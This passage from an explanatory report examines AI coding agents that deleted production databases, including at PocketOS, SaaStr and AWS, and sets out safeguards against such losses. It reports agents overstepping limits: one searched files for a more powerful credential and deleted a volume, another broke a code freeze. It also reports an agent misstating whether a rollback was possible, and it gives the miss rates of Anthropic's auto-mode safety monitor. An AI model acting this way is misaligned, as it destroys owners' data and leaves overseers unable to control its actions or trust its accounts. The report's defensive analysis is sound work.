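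Cyera also describes the agents in its study as each "doing exactly what it was told", and later as deleting things nobody told them to delete. The second description is right for SaaStr and PocketOS. A more accurate theory would be that agents apply the limits an employee would assume, but unreliably. That would also account for the large differences between models in tests, which are hard to explain if an agent has only a goal.

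Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, similarly argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift. He adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. By Lemkin's account, Replit's agent did keep going, breaking the freeze again within seconds of a later warning. The agent on Supabase is a counterexample, because it stopped to check for damage and then told its user.

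These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The agent issued the command because of how the model behaved, and the command worked because the permissions and tool design allowed it. People can accept both explanations and still disagree about who should be held responsible for the loss.

### Who blamed whom

Companies mostly blamed something other than the product they were selling. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the user. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro "puts developers in control" because users configure which actions it can take. Cooper at Railway blamed a "rogue customer AI". Madden blamed older versions of his own company's software, in an article promoting the new version.

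Masad is an exception. He called the deletion unacceptable, as Fortune (2025) reported, without blaming Lemkin for the set-up.

The owners also disagreed about who was to blame. Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the incident was his fault, because he had delegated commands he should have reviewed and relied on backups he had never fully tested. He later told Rootly that Claude was not to blame. Crane called his own case a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, but did not list PocketOS as being at fault.

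Many programmers thought it should. Crane, posting as jeremyccrane, defended himself on the forum Hacker News in the discussion *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. He wrote that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules and thought it had protected its keys. One participant replied that the blame was entirely Crane's. Another, whose team reviews its failures without blaming individuals, said that PocketOS still had to revoke its over-powerful tokens and test its backups itself. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, criticised Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited power and PocketOS for storing one in its code.

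That division of blame seems about right. Railway could have changed how its tokens and immediate deletions worked, and Crane didn't know how much power his token had. But PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company. Cursor's share is harder to judge without knowing whether Crane had left its approval step on.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Supabase loss lists Anthropic as a developer of the system, the Reddit user among those who deployed it, and Supabase and Prisma among the systems implicated. It doesn't divide the blame among them.

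### An engineer's deletion at GitLab

People deleted production databases long before AI agents existed. One of the best documented cases happened on 31 January 2017 at GitLab, which hosts software projects. The company's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives a detailed timeline.

GitLab ran a primary database and a secondary one that continuously copied it. A surge in load that evening made the secondary fall so far behind that copying stopped. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything again. The copying program then printed nothing useful while it waited for the primary to start sending data. This was normal, but it wasn't in GitLab's instructions. An engineer suspected that leftover files were the problem and tried to delete the secondary's database directory, but deleted the primary's by mistake.

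The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two. By then about 300 GB had gone.

GitLab's backups failed as well. Its daily exports had not been working because the export program was made for an older version of the database. The program emailed error messages, but the receiving mail server rejected them. Nobody had turned on disk snapshots for the database servers. GitLab restored its data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for a test in staging. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the changes made in those six hours, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

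Almost every row of the table has an equivalent in the GitLab incident. The engineer had legitimate access, misread a tool's behaviour, mistook one system for another, and then found that the backups didn't work. Abdelwahab writes that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, but GitLab's engineer knew the difference between a primary and a secondary and still deleted the wrong one. The permanent loss was greater than in most of the agent incidents.

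The GitLab incident most resembles the one at DataTalks.Club, where somebody had a good reason to delete one thing and deleted another. It is less like the one at PocketOS, where the agent was working on an unrelated task and searched other files for a more powerful credential, since the GitLab engineer did neither. GitLab shows that mistaken targets and broken backups are ordinary human problems, but not that engineers would behave as the PocketOS agent did. One case also isn't enough to tell whether people or agents delete databases more often per task.

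GitLab traced the outage by repeatedly asking "why?" Part of the load that had stopped the copying came from a job deleting an employee's account, which staff had scheduled by accident after a troll reported the employee for abuse. By 2020, GitLab's incident review template, used in its *2020-10-24* (2020), included the rule that a root cause can "never be a person". Somebody will make the same mistake again, so naming the person responsible doesn't remove the danger.

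By that standard, blaming "user error", as Amazon did, ends the inquiry too early, and so does blaming the AI. The standard needs some adjustment for models, though. A company can't retrain an engineer never to confuse two servers, but a model's developer can train it to check before deleting, and every customer who uses the model benefits. Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore usefully end the inquiry at the model's behaviour, but a customer who can't change the model cannot.

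### What a confession is worth

After the loss, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed the rules it had broken and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Guccione called the explanation revealing. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's agent told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking".

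A model writes an answer like this the same way it writes any other, by generating a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, including its instructions, its commands and their results. Unless the model wrote down its reasoning at the time, the conversation contains no record of why it chose the command. The question also implies that the agent did something wrong and had a reason for it. Someone else given the same transcript and told to apologise could have written most of the answer Crane received.

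Some of the confession is still useful because it can be checked against a full transcript, including the agent's statements that Crane had never asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation. But the agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. That is a claim about what it believed, and could be a plausible explanation the model came up with afterwards.

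Replit's agent shows that such accounts can be wrong. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported that the agent had called a rollback impossible, but that the rollback worked. If the agent was wrong about its own platform, its claim that it panicked deserves even less weight, because nobody can check it.

An agent's admission of guilt isn't evidence that it was at fault either. The agent on Supabase told its user that the database was destroyed and that the agent itself was to blame. The database was destroyed, and it was valuable that the agent reported this without being asked. Whether the agent was to blame is a matter of judgement, and Madden, whose company made the tool, disagrees with the agent.

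Participants in jeremyccrane's thread argued about whether it is unfair to distrust models' explanations of their own actions. One pointed out that people also invent reasons for what they have done, citing experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Another objected that damaged brains are a poor guide to healthy ones. A third said that Anthropic's experiments on introspection count against the claim that models have no access to their earlier thoughts. But even if a model has some access, a particular explanation could still be wrong. And if people's explanations are unreliable too, investigators should check both people's and models' explanations against other records.

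A hosting company's log can show which credential sent a request, when, and what the request deleted. The agent's session log shows what the agent had read by then and which commands it tried first. At PocketOS, the session log could show whether the agent ever looked up which environments used the volume. At AWS, it could show whether Kiro asked for permission and whether the engineer agreed, which would settle much of the argument over "user error".

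Session logs may also include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, such as the "read-only" note at Wisp. This reasoning is better evidence of why the model acted than an apology, but it isn't proof, because it can leave out whatever determined the choice.

If a session was saved, the developer can test the cause more directly by replaying it from just before the deletion, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their tests, and changing one detail. No investigator could do this with GitLab's engineer. For PocketOS, the developer could add the word "production" to the volume's name. If the agent then stopped deleting the volume, confusion about the target would be a likely cause. If the agent still deleted it, the explanation in its confession would probably be wrong.

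## Which safeguards would have prevented the losses

A company can limit what an agent's command can destroy without knowing why the agent chose it. The table shows how the usual safeguards would probably have worked in the five incidents if they had been in place.

| Safeguard | SaaStr | AWS Cost Explorer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Website on Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Prevents the loss | Probably prevents it | Only if limited to the duplicates | Prevents it, but Railway had no such token | Only by keeping the agent off the live database |
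| Short-lived tokens | No help | No help | No help | Probably prevents it | No help |
| Separate production credentials | Prevents it | No help | Prevents it if each project has its own | Only if the agent can't find the production token | Prevents it |
| Approval of deletions | Probably prevents it | Probably, with a second person | No help, the owner agreed | Probably prevents it | Doubtful |
| Deletion protection or soft delete | No help | Possibly prevents it | Saves the database, not the servers | Data recoverable | No help |
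| Restoring to an earlier moment | Data recoverable | No data lost | History deleted with the database | History lost if stored in the volume | Data recoverable |
| Backup under another account | Data recoverable | No data lost | Data recoverable | Data recoverable | Data recoverable |

No single safeguard would have prevented all five losses. An outside backup would have helped wherever records disappeared, whatever the agent did, but customers would still have gone without the service until somebody restored it.

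### Narrow permissions and short-lived tokens

Under least privilege, Replit's agent would have had a read-only account during SaaStr's freeze, and PocketOS's token would have allowed only domain edits. Kiro could have had a role that let it repair Cost Explorer's servers but not delete the environment, if a repair could have fixed the fault.

Narrow credentials are harder to set up when the task itself involves deleting things. Grigorev wanted Claude Code to remove duplicate servers, so it needed permission to delete servers. Someone would have had to label the duplicates before a credential could be limited to them. The developer using Supabase wanted the agent to change the database's structure. Supabase uses Postgres, where a table's owner can both alter and drop it, and ordinary permissions can't allow one without the other.

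A short-lived token stops working minutes or hours after the server issues it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, explains that this matters for agents because most tokens work for anyone who presents them, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The agent found Crane's token in an unrelated file. If the token had expired an hour after he finished with his domains, the agent could not have used it.

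NIST also points to tokens that work only if the program using them proves it holds a matching secret key. An agent that finds such a token can't use it without the key, though it could find the key too if it were stored in a nearby file.

Credential expiry would not have helped in the other four incidents, because the agents used access that was supposed to be working at the time. Kiro reportedly deleted the environment even though AWS roles already issue temporary credentials.

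### Separate credentials for staging and production

Giving the agent a login without access to production would have protected SaaStr and the website on Supabase, where the agents were doing development work directly on live data. It would also have protected DataTalks.Club if Grigorev had kept each project in its own AWS account and given the agent a login only for the new project's account. The "destroy" command would then have failed on every object in the course platform.

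It would not have helped with Cost Explorer, because the engineers wanted Kiro to fix something in production.

Separation failed at PocketOS because the agent looked for another credential when the staging one didn't work. A company therefore has to consider every credential an agent could find, as well as the one it gives the agent. For agents on a developer's own computer, NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a container, where the agent can run commands but can't reach the rest of the machine. If the PocketOS agent had run in a sandbox without Crane's token file, it couldn't have found the token.

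A sandbox can also restrict network access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends blocking connections by default where possible and permitting only those a task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. With connections blocked by default, the agent at PocketOS could not have contacted Railway's API unless somebody had permitted it.

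### How agents decide when to ask

Coding agents typically treat commands differently depending on how much harm they could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes one such system. In auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control usually makes those edits reversible. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model that takes the place of a human approver. OpenAI's Codex has a mode called Auto-review.

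Anthropic's second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier commands. Its more than 20 default rules block actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and searches for usable credentials. When the model blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

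One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the PocketOS case. In it, an agent got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, which the second model should block. A similar check in Cursor could have prevented the deletion by stopping the agent before it had a token to use.

The DataTalks.Club deletion would have been harder for the second model to catch. Grigorev wanted to delete the duplicates and had agreed to "destroy", and the model would not have seen the contents of the state file. In the Supabase case, the second model would have had to know that "migrate diff" empties the shadow database and notice that the agent had named the live database as the shadow.

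Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

In Anthropic's tests, people were worse than the second model at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly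 dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it didn't run that command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused six that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110, so adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

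The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. NIST compares this approval fatigue to an attack in which criminals send login requests to somebody's phone until the person accepts one. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Many may not have recognised the danger, or may not have read any prompts carefully, even at the start.

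The testers had no data of their own at risk, so an owner watching an agent work on a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and was announcing auto mode as its default. Anthropic's evidence from real use also favours auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

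Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, as Grigorev's did. Among command-line users, 43% have approved rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so it can do almost anything a shell command could.

These results weaken Cyera's advice to put human approval of irreversible actions first. Cyera says approval would cover most of the 65 deletions in its collection, but an approval step prevents a deletion only if the person asked refuses. If owners refused as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, approval would stop about nine of the 65.

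Approval can work better if people see fewer requests and each one is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A useful request for "terraform destroy" would name the production database instead of showing only the command. Railway's staged changes, which Abdelwahab describes, follow this principle by collecting a user's changes into one list for review before any take effect.

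In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand recommended that companies require a person to approve actions such as deleting critical records. They also recommended that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. This would have made little difference on Supabase, because neither the developer nor the agent would have listed "migrate diff" as an action that needs approval.

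### Instructions and permissions

Written instructions affect what agents do. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the UK's AI Security Institute told it not to use the internet, but it didn't stop entirely. A sandbox with no internet connection would have blocked the remaining attacks unless the agent found a way out of it.

An instruction also covers only what its author thought of, as the PocketOS rule about git commands showed. According to DIGIT, the NCSC warns that an agent "may interpret instructions and goals in literal or unexpected ways".

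An instruction also can't correct an agent's misunderstanding of what it is doing. A rule against changes would not have helped at Wisp, because the agent already believed it was only reading the database. A read-only account blocks changes regardless of what the agent believes.

The same applies to Anthropic's second model, which is better than most people at spotting danger but still relies on judgement. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The NCSC tells companies not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent's software.

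### Deletion protection and soft delete

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a hosting service refuse to delete something until somebody turns the setting off. If Grigorev had turned it on for his database at AWS, "destroy" would have deleted the servers but not the database, and he could have rebuilt the servers from his configuration files. AWS offers a similar setting for whole environments built with CloudFormation. That setting might have stopped Kiro, if Quinn is right that Kiro used CloudFormation.

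The setting protects well against mistakes because turning it off takes a separate, deliberate step. It protects less well against an agent that tries to get around every refusal, so the agent's credential should not have permission to turn the setting off.

A soft delete would have let PocketOS recover its volume itself, but a 48-hour window may be too short for a company that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data may be gone.

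Neither safeguard would have helped SaaStr or the developer on Supabase. Their agents deleted data inside a running database but left the database and its volume in place. A host that refuses or delays only volume deletions would not stop someone from dropping a table.

### Restoring to an earlier moment

Point-in-time recovery is the remedy for dropped tables. The host keeps a full snapshot of the database and a continuous log of every change made since. To recover, it loads the snapshot into a new database and replays the log, stopping just before the destructive command. The owner needs to know when the command ran. Wisp's session log recorded the command at 14:32:39, so an owner with such a log could restore the database to 14:32:38.

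How much data an owner loses depends on the age of the newest usable copy. If a rental company records ten bookings an hour, day and night, and an agent deletes its database, the company loses ten bookings for every hour between the copy and the deletion.

| Newest usable copy | Time lost | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Backup from 90 days ago | 2,160 hours | 21,600 |
| Nightly backup, made at 2 a.m. | 13 hours | 130 |
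| Log copied to safe storage every five minutes | 5 minutes at most | 0 or 1 |

With the nightly backup, the company would lose 120 bookings on average, and up to 240 if the deletion came just before the next backup. PocketOS was in the situation described in the first row until Railway recovered its data. The first row also leaves out changes to older records, such as bookings cancelled since the backup, which the restored copy would show as live.

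Point-in-time recovery can erase new records. An app may keep running after an agent empties its tables, as Wisp's did, and accept new data. If the rental company noticed after three hours, it would have taken 30 new bookings in the meantime, and rolling the live database back to 3 p.m. would erase them. It is safer to restore the old data into a separate database and then combine it with the new records.

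A seven-day log, like Replit's, is long enough to recover from an emptied database, which people notice quickly, but not from errors that go undetected for a month.

### Backups under another account

A log is useless if it is deleted with the database, as Grigorev's automatic snapshots were. A company also needs copies that its usual credentials can't delete, either in a separate account with the same host or with another host. Such copies would have made the data recoverable at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS and on the Supabase website, whichever command the agent had run.

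Backups have to be kept separate enough that an agent can't delete them. If the backup program runs on the developer's laptop with a login that can also delete backups, an agent looking for credentials may find that login. The program should be able to add new copies but not delete old ones. It should also keep several copies, because if it keeps only the latest, the first backup after an agent clears the tables will replace a good copy with an empty one.

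Kaplan, in *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*, treats the loss of backups along with their volume as a result of the provider's design, which customers don't usually control. This is only partly fair, because customers can still export their data. PocketOS had done so, but its last export was three months old. The other common weakness is that a company may not discover a broken backup until it needs one, as happened with GitLab's failed exports.

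### Official guidance and how far companies follow it

Official bodies recommend most of these safeguards, though much of their advice on agents is still provisional. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC's May 2026 guidance draws on the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 and advises giving agents the minimum access they need for the shortest time. On 20 August, after several incidents of unintended behaviour by AI models, the NCSC issued more detailed advice, which recommends a distinct identity for each agent and short-lived credentials. The NCSC calls this advice interim and is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

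The August advice also includes having a way to halt an agent immediately. That would help with an agent that keeps making mistakes, but probably not in PocketOS's case, where the request that deleted the database took nine seconds.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft NIST plan, published in February, for showing how existing security standards apply to agents. In an August post that drew on public comments on the plan, NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete "entire datasets or codebases" and describes the underlying problems as decades old. NIST published a second post, on design principles, in October.

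In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). The list highlights identity and privilege abuse, but it presents the threats mainly as ways for attackers to subvert an agent. None of the five incidents involved an attacker, so OWASP's principle of "least agency" fits them better. As the login company Auth0 explains the principle, companies should limit both what an agent can access and how much it may do without checking back. This would restrict the kind of freedom that Kiro reportedly had.

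The best available figures on adoption come from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), which reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Require human approval or review for high-impact actions | 53% |
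| Give an agent its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| Renew agents' credentials continuously or for each use | 20% |
| Base an agent's access on its own permissions | 18% |

A third of respondents didn't know how often their organisations changed agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. Nobody checked these answers, so organisations may do better or worse than they suggest. The 74% figure that Aembit quotes for agents with too much access measures opinion. It is the share of respondents who agreed, 21% strongly and 53% somewhat, that agents often get more access than they need.

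The 53% figure probably overestimates how many organisations would have caught these commands, because an approval step for "high-impact actions" might not cover every way of deleting a database. The survey was about identity and access, and its published findings include no figure for soft deletes or outside backups. In a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents most often logged in with fixed API keys, passwords and shared accounts, and PocketOS lost its database through a fixed key.

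### What the safeguards cost

Organisations have practical reasons for falling short. Lending an agent an engineer's login takes minutes, but 27% of Baron's respondents, or 40% of those who could give an estimate, said that setting up and maintaining logins for a typical agent took four or more days of engineering work.

Anthropic describes its own sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Blocking an agent's access to the database also prevents it from finding out why a customer's order failed.

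Approval steps take the most time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every file change and command can't start a long task and walk away. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that difference may be because busier programmers chose auto mode, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

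Anthropic measured the trade-off between safety and interruptions in its tests. Its second model runs a quick check, then a more careful one on anything the quick check flags. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of normal ones. With both checks, the system missed 17% of dangerous actions but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of normal ones. Anthropic chose to use both, accepting more missed dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions.

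The six agencies give the most restrictive advice, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following that advice would have prevented the Kiro outage and probably most of the other losses. It would also rule out much of what companies now use agents for. In Baron's survey, 41% of organisations used agents to run infrastructure or other IT operations, and only 15% kept them out of production.

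Soft deletes and outside backups avoid most of this conflict, because the agent can work at full speed with the same permissions. The owner pays for extra storage and has to test the backups. The agent can still take the service down, as Kiro reportedly did for 13 hours without losing data.
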